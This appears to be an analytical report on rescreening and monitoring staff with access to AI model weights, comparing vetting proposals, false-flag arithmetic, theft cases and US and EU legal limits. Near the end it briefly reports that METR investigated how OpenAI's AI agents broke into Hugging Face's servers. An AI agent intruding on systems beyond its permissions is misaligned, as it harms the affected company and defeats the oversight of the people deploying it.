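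Under the draft, a company first gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical systems. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. The company reviews these ratings every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly. Outside developers' staff also receive levels.

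Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US clearance applicants, and the company checks it against sources a private employer may lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the person and their referees about character and reliability.

Each level adds to the duties of the one below. Staff at the bottom two levels sign a non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At SenL-3 they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at SenL-4 they give notice of travel. SenL-5 adds special rules for custodians and restrictions that continue after employment ends. Staff sign their agreements again at least once a year.

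The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens at higher levels to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a job at a higher SenL or whose monitoring produces a serious enough alert. If signs of risk appear, the insider threat team, which brings together security, legal and human resources staff, can have the person's access suspended.

As a custodian at SenL-5, the engineer would have to give notice of each of her three trips to see her father, so the company would learn within weeks that something had changed. Unless she disclosed her debt herself, the company might not learn of it until her next rescreening, because the duties that Thiergart and colleagues list cover contacts, second jobs and travel but do not mention money.

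### Comparing the intervals

RAND's interval between checks at SL3 is less than half as long as the shortest one in the SL5 draft, although the draft is meant to protect against much stronger attackers. If changes in people's lives are spread evenly over time, the average wait between a change and the next check would be more than twice as long under the draft.

| Rescreening interval | Average wait from a change to the next check | Chance that a check falls within three months of the change | Share of cases that debt checks might prevent |
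|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (RAND, SL3) | 3 months | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 13 months (SL5 draft, top tier) | 6.5 months | 23% | 1 in 17 |
| 18 months (SL5 draft, bottom tier) | 9 months | 17% | 1 in 24 |

The last column reuses the rough assumptions of the earlier debt calculation, including a six-month build-up, and assumes that each rescreening includes a credit check. The result for 13 months is about 6 per cent, nearly the same as for a yearly check.

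The SL5 draft's longer intervals between checks are easier to defend because it also includes monitoring between checks and rescreening after an alert, which should catch some changes sooner. The scheduled check then matters mainly for changes that neither monitoring nor the employee has revealed. RAND doesn't specify rescreening after an alert alongside its six-monthly check, though its insider threat programme could lead to it.

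Moving from the bottom tier to the top shortens the average wait by only two and a half months. The tiers differ much more in the depth of the check and in what staff must report between checks. So a company with a limited budget would probably lose little by using one interval for everyone and spending the savings on better interviews for its custodians.

### Doubts about private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but they describe private vetting as inherently limited, and their first open question is whether it is sufficient. Companies might need classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legal powers to vet people adequately against SL5 attackers. The draft compares these attackers to operations with 1,000 experts and budgets of up to a billion dollars.

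In the meantime, the draft relies less on any individual. It requires two authorised people for important operations on the weights, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, partly because private vetting is weak. Two people must also be present at all times in the areas where staff handle the protected models. These rules would offer some protection even if rescreening missed an employee recruited by a state.

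Gekker and colleagues argue for bringing government methods into AI companies. The experts they consulted ranked background checks adapted from government ones tenth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. They did not include vetting in their ten most important priorities, where audits of AI companies' security ranked seventh. The rankings rest on the judgement of a little over 20 people, so small differences in rank mean little. They are consistent with the view that vetting is a fairly cheap addition to other security measures but a poor substitute for them.

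The paper describes two ways to adapt the checks. The government could extend security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could investigate them using selected parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Either could go deeper than an employer's checks because government investigators have broader legal authority, and a false statement to them can lead to legal consequences as well as the loss of a job.

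Gekker and colleagues say that a check at hiring is not enough. They want companies to update their checks periodically, and whenever a person's access to sensitive information changes significantly, to notice changes in finances, foreign travel or behaviour. They do not propose an interval. They also want companies to employ people who understand how to decide clearance cases. Such people would be needed to judge what a recheck finds. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict vetting could slow research, put off talented people and leave too much depending on a few staff.

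Section 1627 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 has been cited as a possible legal model and listed among proposals. It concerns insider threats and workforce protection at companies that supply AI to the Defense Department, so it would not reach a developer without such contracts. Unsettled questions include which companies the president would designate and how the government would enforce the rules.

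The timetables also conflict. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. Counting from the paper's publication in July 2026, companies would reach SL5 in 2031 or later, at least two years after the task force's target. Companies can start on the staff measures sooner than on new buildings or chips, but they first need the agreement of a government partner that could search its own records.

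### The requirements side by side

The table separates what developers must do from what others have offered or proposed.

| Source | People covered | What it rechecks after hiring | How often | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (law) | Left to the developer's framework | Whatever the framework promises | Risk reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Regulators, from the developer's reports |
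| EU code of practice (binding on signatories) | Insiders at companies that sign | Protection against insider threats | No interval in the clause on insiders | European AI Office, from the company's description |
| NSPM-11 (offer) | Staff of willing companies | Unspecified help with vetting | Unspecified | Federal agencies could assist |
| Delaney and colleagues (proposal) | Employees and contractors with access to internal models | Rule breaches, flagged behaviour and numbers with access | With each risk report | Regulators, in confidence |
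| RAND on weights, SL3 (proposal) | People with access to weights or sensitive systems | "Extensive screening", contents unspecified | Every six months | The company; outside testers try insider attacks |
| RAND on know-how, level 4 (proposal) | Staff with access to the most sensitive research | Relationships, travel, movements and communications | Continuously, with approval before travel | The company's own security team |
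| Thiergart and colleagues (proposal) | All staff, in five tiers | Disclosure form and lawful records; interviews at the top two tiers | Every 18 to 13 months, and after a move to a higher tier or an alert | The company, perhaps with government help |
| Gekker and colleagues (proposal) | Staff with access to sensitive AI | Finances, foreign travel and behaviour | Periodically, and after significant changes in access | The company, with government support |

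## Whether monitoring prevents theft

RAND's six-monthly screening and the five tiers of the SL5 draft rest mainly on expert judgement, and no AI developer appears to have published figures on how many thefts its staff checks have stopped. Such checks could reduce theft in three ways. A check might detect a risky change in someone's life before they take anything. Knowing that checks continue might deter someone who is tempted. A check might also limit the loss by exposing a thief before they finish.

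### The evidence each effect would need

| Effect | Evidence that would show it | Why it is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The share of eventual thieves whom the check flagged beforehand, and the share of honest staff it flagged | There are few known thieves, and studies of them rarely include honest colleagues |
| Deterrence | Fewer thefts among staff who know that checks continue than among similar staff without checks | A theft that somebody decides against leaves no trace |
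| Limiting loss | Less time between the first copy and its discovery, and less material taken | Investigators often learn the true start date late, or never |

A study of whether checks can detect thieves has to include honest staff, because a check that flagged every employee would flag every thief in advance without distinguishing them from anyone else. Herbig's study of American spies included no honest colleagues, so it can't provide this evidence.

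Measures that limit loss are the easiest to test, because a company can stage a theft. Testers try to copy a protected file, and the company times how long its security staff take to notice. Copying a leading model's weights takes hours over an ordinary connection, so it matters whether staff notice within an hour or a day. Suitability checks are much harder to test this way, because a company can have a stranger make a suspicious approach to an employee, as RAND suggests, but it can't stage a divorce or a bankruptcy.

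Because thefts are hidden, a count of known incidents can mislead. Suppose ten employees across an industry steal in a year and their companies discover two of them. If better checks deter four of the ten and expose three of the other six, thefts fall from ten to six, but discovered thefts rise from two to three. A regulator who counted only discovered thefts would conclude that the checks had made things worse.

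The rarity of theft is just as much of a problem. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 people with access steals each year and that a checking programme halves the rate. Researchers comparing two equal groups, one with the programme and one without, would need about 65 discovered thefts to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At those rates, that would take roughly 174,000 person-years of access, or about 350 years for a company with 500 such people and 17 years for an industry with 10,000.

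A clean record is weak evidence too. With 500 people and the same yearly risk, a company that did no checks would have a 29 per cent chance of going five years without a theft.

### Why most flags are false

When a check looks for something rare, most of the people it flags are honest. Three numbers determine how many. The base rate, b, is how common real risks are in the group. The detection rate, d, is the share of real risks that the check flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else that it flags. Then:

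share of flagged people who are real risks = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The fraction is the proportion of staff who are real risks and get flagged, divided by the proportion who get flagged for any reason.

Suppose 500 people at a company have access to the weights. Each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year, and the check flags half of the would-be thieves and 5 per cent of everyone else. The 1 in 2,000 figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true yearly risk at an AI company. The 5 per cent is close to the yearly rate of new alerts in the US government's continuous vetting. A detection rate of one half is generous, because by the earlier rough estimate, even a check that found every recorded debt in time would detect only a quarter of cases.

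The company should expect one thief every four years on average. The check flags half of them, or one every eight years. It also flags 5 per cent of the 499 or so honest staff, about 25 a year. Over eight years, the company would investigate about 200 honest people and one thief, and miss another thief. The probability that a flagged person is a thief is 0.00025 ÷ (0.00025 + 0.049975), or about 0.5 per cent.

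Each row of the next table changes one part of the example, except the row in which the check flags staff more readily and both rates rise.

| Change to the example | False flags a year | Time between true flags | Flagged people who are real risks (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 8 years | 1 in 200 |
| Yearly risk of 1 in 200 | 25 | 10 months | 1 in 21 |
| Yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 | 25 | 80 years | 1 in 2,000 |
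| Check flags every real risk | 25 | 4 years | 1 in 100 |
| Check wrongly flags only 1 per cent | 5 | 8 years | 1 in 41 |
| More suspicious check: 90 per cent detected, 20 per cent wrongly flagged | 100 | 4.4 years | 1 in 445 |
| 250 people with access | 12.5 | 16 years | 1 in 200 |

Detecting every thief would only double the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false positive rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise that share almost fivefold. In practice, though, a company that sets a stricter threshold for flags will usually miss more thieves.

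In the starting example, a flagged person is about ten times as likely to be a real risk as the average colleague. That likelihood is still small, so a flag is a good enough reason to question someone but not to fire them. If a careful reviewer then clears nine in ten of the honest people and keeps eight in ten of the real risks under suspicion, the company is left with two or three false suspicions a year, and about 1 in 26 of the people still under suspicion is a real risk.

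A check with so many false flags can still be worth its price. If each review costs $5,000, the company spends $125,000 a year and about $1 million for each true flag. If responding to a true flag prevents the theft half the time, each prevented theft costs $2 million, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. These figures leave out the harm to people wrongly flagged, which may matter more than the money.

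### Fewer people with access

Halving the number of people with access from 500 to 250 halves the expected number of thieves, from one every four years to one every eight. The check in the example could achieve the same reduction among 500 people only if every flag of a real risk led to a successful intervention. The smaller company needs no check to get this reduction, and any check it runs produces half as many false flags.

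If only 20 people can copy the weights, which is RAND's SL3 limit, one thief would be expected every 100 years and the check would wrongly flag one person a year. This assumes that people who lose access cannot get the weights another way, and that the 20 who keep access are no riskier than those who lost it. The second assumption is doubtful, because an outsider who wants the weights would focus on those 20.

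Reducing access can conflict with how an AI company works. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Two people said the company had begun to change, and one of them said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states. The complaints concern code and research, so they don't show how many people could access the weights.

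### The critical path

Employers could improve the odds by looking for combinations of warning signs instead of single ones. The best-known attempt is the critical-path model that Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in 2015, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. They describe four elements that build on one another:

- predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or serious difficulty in dealing with other people
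- stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial
- concerning behaviour, such as security violations or open conflict with colleagues
- a poor response from the organisation, which ignores the signs or handles them in a way that makes matters worse

Under the model, the risk rises as someone accumulates more of these elements. The hypothetical engineer with the debt and the sick father has two stressors but no known predisposition and no concerning behaviour, so she has not gone far along the path. If her manager hastily dismissed her over the missed payments, the company would add another element. The model therefore fits NPSA's warnings about poor management, and it gives an employer a way to reduce the risk besides monitoring staff.

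Studies of people who did harm don't show how many harmless employees have the same combination of signs. Suppose that 80 per cent of thieves have a stressor and some concerning behaviour, as do 10 per cent of other employees. If 1 in 2,000 employees were a thief in a given year, only about 1 in 250 of those with that combination would be a thief.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the model against similar staff who did no harm. Researchers could run one with personnel files on, say, 100 known insiders and several hundred colleagues in the same jobs. The assessors must not know which files belong to insiders, because someone who knows the outcome tends to read warnings into ordinary events, such as a convicted spy's three flights to visit a sick father.

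Until someone runs such a test, the model is more useful for organising an inquiry into a person who has already given cause for concern than for identifying thieves among staff.

### Aldrich Ames and the visible money

Ames began selling secrets in April 1985, partly because of his debts, but the sign his colleagues could see was his wealth. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and he drove a Jaguar, on a government salary that never reached $70,000. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He was arrested in 1994, and the Senate intelligence committee reviewed the case that year.

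A colleague told CIA investigators about Aldrich Ames's spending in late 1989, more than four years after he began spying and more than four years before the FBI arrested him. Ames had said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and for a long time nobody checked the story properly.

The CIA had known since the mid-1980s that the Soviet Union was arresting the agency's sources. In 1992 the CIA team looking for the cause compared Ames's bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official, and found that large deposits had followed the meetings.

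A continuing check could have found the house as soon as he bought it, since property sales are public, and a reviewer who asked for proof of the family money might have ended the case years earlier. But he had passed the first secrets four years before he bought the house. The case is strong evidence that a scheduled recheck can miss a spy whose finances are visibly wrong. The fault was mostly in how investigators assessed the information, as in some of the CPNI cases.

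The CIA learned that it had a traitor because its sources were being killed and imprisoned. An AI developer whose weights have gone to a foreign state may get no comparable signal.

### Linwei Ding and the outside company

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, the former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

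The files were about the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers, and the accounts don't mention model weights. The dates below come from the prosecution's case, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* and NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account |
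| Around June 2022 | He discusses becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu |
| Late 2022 | He travels to China, visits Rongshu and begins joining investor meetings |
| 2 May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| 2023 | He founds his own company in China, Zhisuan |
| Late 2023 | He applies to a Chinese government-backed talent programme |
| December 2023 | Further uploads alert Google; he copies the files to his own computer |

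Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either company. The Justice Department reported in January that he had promised in his application to the talent programme to help China reach an international level of computing power.

A credit check on Ding would probably have shown nothing, because the published accounts describe ambition, not debt. A nationality rule based on US export law would have missed him, since he became a permanent resident in 2021. A duty to report outside work would have covered his talks with Rongshu, but they began a few weeks after the first upload, and he did not disclose them. A duty to report foreign travel would have applied in late 2022.

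If a reviewer had noticed the trip and stopped him on 1 December 2022, he would already have uploaded about 56 per cent of the files, assuming an even pace. Stopping him then would still have been worthwhile for a large collection of documents, but a thief who copies a model's weights usually needs to succeed only once.

Activity monitoring detected Ding 19 months after the theft began. Google's investigators then found that he had made it look as if he was in the office while he was in China. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained agent working for a state would presumably have been harder to notice. But the uploads were visible on Google's systems from the first day, so better activity monitoring could have caught Ding much sooner than any inquiry into his private life.

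### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has found against him.

According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September. The company concluded that it had been installed about two days earlier. Camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that staff found the device during a routine check.

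OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the recording device and work out who planted it. Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee* quotes a security adviser, Adam Pilton, who thought people had done the main work, with the models supporting them. Either way, the search for the culprit began only after the recorder was found. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer left a bag in the office on 5 October containing his identity card and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him four days later, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

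The alleged foreign contacts are the part of the case most relevant to continuing suitability. In a court filing described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors alleged that the engineer was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune, adds that investigators found he had asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the state's AI company.

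His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he let investigators see his phone. They point to his 15 years in the country, his 2020 green card, and the citizenship interview he was due to attend on 6 November. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

Prosecutors have since said, in a November filing reported in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), that the former engineer's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many of which included discussions of possible trade secrets. They said his phone also held a photograph of a confidential partnership document. A few days earlier, they had told the court that they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets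 or acted for a foreign government.

On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

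A continuing check might have picked up at least one of the contacts, because it took place in front of other people. The Financial Times reported that the Saudi communications minister had attended a round table that the engineer hosted in San Francisco in September. But OpenAI was itself meeting the same ministry, so a reviewer might reasonably have seen an employee with useful connections, which is what most employees in that position would have been. A repeated job offer from a member of a ruling family would have been easier to judge, if the engineer had reported it.

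Whether a recheck came at a useful time would have depended on luck. The engineer joined in July 2025. On the 13-month cycle that the SL5 draft proposes for its top tier, his first rescreening would have fallen in August 2026, when prosecutors say he was in contact with ministry officials and before the recordings they have described. RAND's six-monthly screening would have fallen in January and July 2026 and then in January 2027, so in this case the less frequent check would have been better timed.

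Even so, a good check may not have changed much. A company worried about his contacts might have taken away his access to weights or code, but the charge concerns a room he already had no authority to use. Locks, cameras and room searches protect against that regardless of what the company knows about an employee's contacts.

### Which steps did the detecting

| Case | What a check on the person might have found | What led to discovery | Time from start to discovery |
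|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | A house bought for cash, four years after he began | Lost agents, then a comparison of bank deposits with meetings | Nearly nine years to arrest |
| Ding | Undisclosed outside roles; travel to China | Unusual uploads on Google's systems | 19 months |
| OpenAI engineer (alleged) | Contact with foreign officials; a job offer | A search of the room, then camera footage | Two days for the device; about three weeks or more for the recordings |

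No scheduled recheck uncovered any of the three. At Coinbase, too, security monitoring first detected support staff opening records without a reason. Activity monitoring and physical searches found misconduct already under way, so they limited losses but did not prevent them. Checks on the person could have given earlier warning only if the person had told the truth or a reviewer had followed up on what others had seen.

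Four cases are a small and biased sample, because checks that work early leave no court record. An employee in trouble gets a loan or a change of duties, for example, and never steals anything. The cases therefore can't show that suitability checks fail in general, but they do show that an employer shouldn't rely on checks to notice a theft that has started.

### Whether people are deterred

Every known theft is a failure of deterrence, so a collection of cases can't show how often deterrence succeeds. In theory, a calculating person holds back when p × L is greater than G, where G is what they expect to gain, L is what they would lose if caught, and p is how likely they think they are to be caught.

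Suppose an engineer thinks she has an even chance of being caught, which would cost her $8 million in shares and future earnings. Her expected loss of $4 million far exceeds a $500,000 bribe but is less than the hypothetical $7.8 million offer for a copy of GPT-4 described earlier. The fear of prison adds to her potential loss, though Ding's punishment was modest. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one year less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months.

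Checks can deter only staff who know about them and think they might be caught. A well-publicised check may therefore deter people even if it detects little, but the effect will fade if staff learn that no one reads the alerts. Describing the checks in detail also helps the people the employer is trying to catch, so the employer can announce that checks take place and keep the particulars private.

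The best evidence on whether having more to lose deters misconduct comes from Dimmock and colleagues, who found that housing losses were more strongly linked to misconduct among financial advisers with less to lose in their careers. The repeat offenders in Egan and colleagues' study give some reason to doubt this deterrent, since being caught once evidently did not stop them, although people who offend twice may differ from everyone else in other ways. Neither study varied how closely advisers were checked, so neither measures the effect of an additional check.

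The people an AI developer fears most are also the hardest to deter. An employee whose child is being threatened has far more to fear than losing a career. An agent working for a state may expect to leave the country before anyone notices the theft, and may have no career at the company worth protecting. Deterrence should work best on an employee who has good career prospects and is tempted by a modest offer.

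A company could learn more without waiting for a theft by introducing continuing checks in some departments before others, in random order. It could then compare departments on smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as unapproved copies, outside work that staff declare, and approaches from outsiders that they report. An increase in reports would suggest that staff had become more candid, but would not show whether the checks had deterred anyone from stealing.

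## Legal limits and costs to staff

A government can require people to give up much of their privacy for access to secrets, but a private employer that rechecks its staff must comply with consumer, disability, labour and data protection law. Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California, as Just Security notes, so that state's rules matter most.

### Consent, notice and credit

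The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. The employer must first tell the person in writing and get their written permission. Before acting against someone because of the report, it must give them a copy so they can point out mistakes. One form signed at hiring can cover later reports if it makes that clear.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires employers to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written authorisation and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Lawyers commonly advise California employers to get fresh authorisation for each check. That is manageable for a yearly recheck of 20 people but awkward for continuous vetting, where a new record can appear on any day. California has a separate act on credit reports, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*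 (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, cites a 2018 ruling that both acts can apply to the same report.

Until 2012, a California employer could obtain a credit report on any applicant or employee, according to the University of California's *new state laws limit use of consumer credit reports for employment purposes*. The California Legislature's *AB 22* (2011) ended that by adding section 1024.5 to the state's Labor Code, which allows such reports only for eight kinds of position, including managers, law enforcement officers and, as vLex's *California Imposes New Background Check Requirements On California Employers* explains, people with access to trade secrets or confidential or proprietary information. The weights of a model that its developer keeps private should qualify, since they are valuable because they are secret. The limits apply to decisions about keeping, promoting or reassigning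 staff as well as hiring them.

The employer must also give written notice before requesting each credit report. Under *Civil Code section 1785.20.5* (Public.Law), the notice must state the specific legal ground for the report, name its source, and include a box to tick for a free copy.

The trade-secret exception depends on the job, not on the employee's conduct. In the earlier example, the company could lawfully look up the engineer's missed payments because she had access to trade secrets at work. A company that opens its code to all its staff therefore gains legal grounds to check nearly everyone's credit. It would learn little from these checks, because credit scores predict misconduct only weakly.

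California employers generally may not use an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, though they may ask about charges still awaiting trial. Arrests are a common trigger for alerts in the government's continuous vetting, so a private company there can't copy that system unchanged.

### Evidence the employee cannot see

Some security specialists think these disclosure duties defeat the purpose of a check. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with the candidate. If a foreign intelligence service is cultivating an engineer, a copy of the report could show the service which of its contacts the company has found.

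Lyons's argument is strongest for routine outside checks on staff whom nobody yet suspects. ICRAA's disclosure duties, as Just Security describes them, apply to reports from third parties, so they don't stop a company from asking its own staff about foreign contacts. Both the federal act and ICRAA also relax the requirement for advance consent when an employer is investigating suspected misconduct.

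Just Security suggests two remedies. The federal government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access, perhaps as part of the vetting help offered in June 2026. Congress could also override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The second remedy isn't in the AI package now before Congress. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the package's original draft would override state laws on how developers build models but leave general privacy and consumer protection laws in place.

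Under either remedy, people could lose work because of evidence they cannot see. An engineer might never learn that a report had confused her with someone with the same name. If secret recommendations contained errors as often as the government's written cases against contractors' staff do, about one in eleven would be faulty, and neither the company nor the employee could find the mistakes.

A company acting on a secret recommendation could reduce the harm to the employee by moving them away from the weights on the same pay rather than dismissing them. An independent person with a security clearance could also read the file and argue the employee's side, as special advocates do in some British national security cases. Neither measure would fully replace the chance to answer an accusation, because an advocate who cannot discuss the evidence with the employee may not know which facts would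 rebut it.

### Medical questions and lie detectors

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may question existing staff about their health only if the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity. In practice, the employer usually needs objective evidence that a particular person's condition prevents them from doing the job or makes them dangerous, and having access to something valuable isn't such evidence.

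The SL5 draft bases its form on a government clearance form that asks about psychological health. Under this rule, a company that copied the whole government form and asked staff to update it would probably break the law. Companies can still act on behaviour, such as threats or repeated security violations, without asking for a diagnosis.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. An employer may ask for one while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. The employer may not dismiss the person on the result alone. The government can test some contractors' staff in intelligence and defence work. California law also forbids private employers from making a test a condition of keeping a job. AI developers lose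 little from these limits because polygraphs can miss spies, as they did when Aldrich Ames passed two tests while he was spying.

### People who avoid treatment

Checks can also deter people from getting help. Surveys of American soldiers who served in Iraq and Afghanistan found that many of those with symptoms of mental illness expected treatment to harm their careers. The surveys covered military careers in general, so they don't isolate the effect of security clearances.

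The fear of losing a clearance over mental health treatment is out of proportion to what adjudicators do. For years, refusals and revocations on psychological grounds alone have made up far less than one per cent of clearance decisions, according to Defense Department figures. The guidelines also forbid adjudicators to hold counselling alone against someone. But the figures on refusals leave out people who avoid doctors because they fear the process. Someone considering therapy may also expect delay, intrusive questions or gossip, even if they eventually keep their access.

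The clearance guidelines also give people a reason not to start treatment, because abandoning it later can raise a concern. The engineer whose marriage has ended and whose father is ill might reasonably decide to say nothing to anyone. The check would then have increased risk, because her untreated distress would be a stressor under the critical-path model.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 of a company's 500 staff with access would benefit from treatment each year, and that the checks deter one in ten of them from seeking it. Over eight years, that comes to 80 cases of missed treatment, while the check in the earlier example would correctly flag one thief. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but it would have to be tiny for the harm to be negligible. Companies can reduce the harm by telling staff that nobody will ask about therapy and by buying counselling from a provider that doesn't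 give the employer names.

### Reading messages and watching screens

American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own systems. In *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*, testimony to a House committee, Dave Walton (2026) describes banks that use AI to search traders' messages for signs of insider trading, and software that searches email, chat and video meetings for harassment. Walton, a lawyer who represents employers, argues that such tools don't inherently threaten the right to organise under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and conditions. Walton's recommended safeguards include being open about the tools' purpose, training managers to recognise protected activity, and using technical controls to stop anyone from targeting organisers with the tools.

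An insider threat programme makes those controls harder to design. Software that looks for resentful staff will find people complaining together about pay, which is lawful and usually harmless, and may also find people complaining about safety.

Private accounts have more protection. California's Labor Code generally stops employers from asking to see staff's personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employer therefore cannot look through somebody's phone as part of a routine suitability check, but sometimes can when investigating a leak.

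Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the British law derived from it, an employee's consent rarely justifies monitoring, because someone who depends on the employer for a living can't freely refuse. The employer normally has to show that a legitimate interest outweighs the intrusion, and has to assess high-risk monitoring in writing before it starts. It needs a further legal ground to process health data. A private employer can process criminal records only where national law allows it, so a yearly criminal check could be lawful in one EU country and unlawful in another. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that monitors staff.

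The European Court of Human Rights set a minimum standard for monitoring employees in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), which concerned an engineer dismissed after his employer read his private messages on a work account. It held that Romania's courts had failed to protect him, partly because they had not established whether the company warned him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring. British and EU staff can also ask for the data an employer holds on them, with exceptions for matters such as crime prevention and national security. Secret findings about an employee would therefore meet the same objection in Europe as in California.

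### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a leak inquiry. This was not a routine recheck, but it involved the same kind of decision, that the company could no longer trust people it had once trusted.

The inquiry followed a news report in September about the design of OpenAI's newest model. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected the three researchers of leaking secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

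In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what the breach was. It denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason.

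In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they were not the source of the leak and did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit investigating how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email, through access she said she had asked the company to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

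All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason only verbally, without details of what he had said or when. He believes the company dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Some facts favour OpenAI. A developer should protect the designs of its models, and Anthropic barred its own staff from sharing model architectures with METR because such information tends to leak. OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad to be allowed to say so.

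Other facts favour the researchers. OpenAI's spokeswoman told reporters that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, and that the use of Signal, which was not approved, was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The deleted messages might have supported either side. Without a specific allegation, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed people who leaked secrets or people who criticised it.

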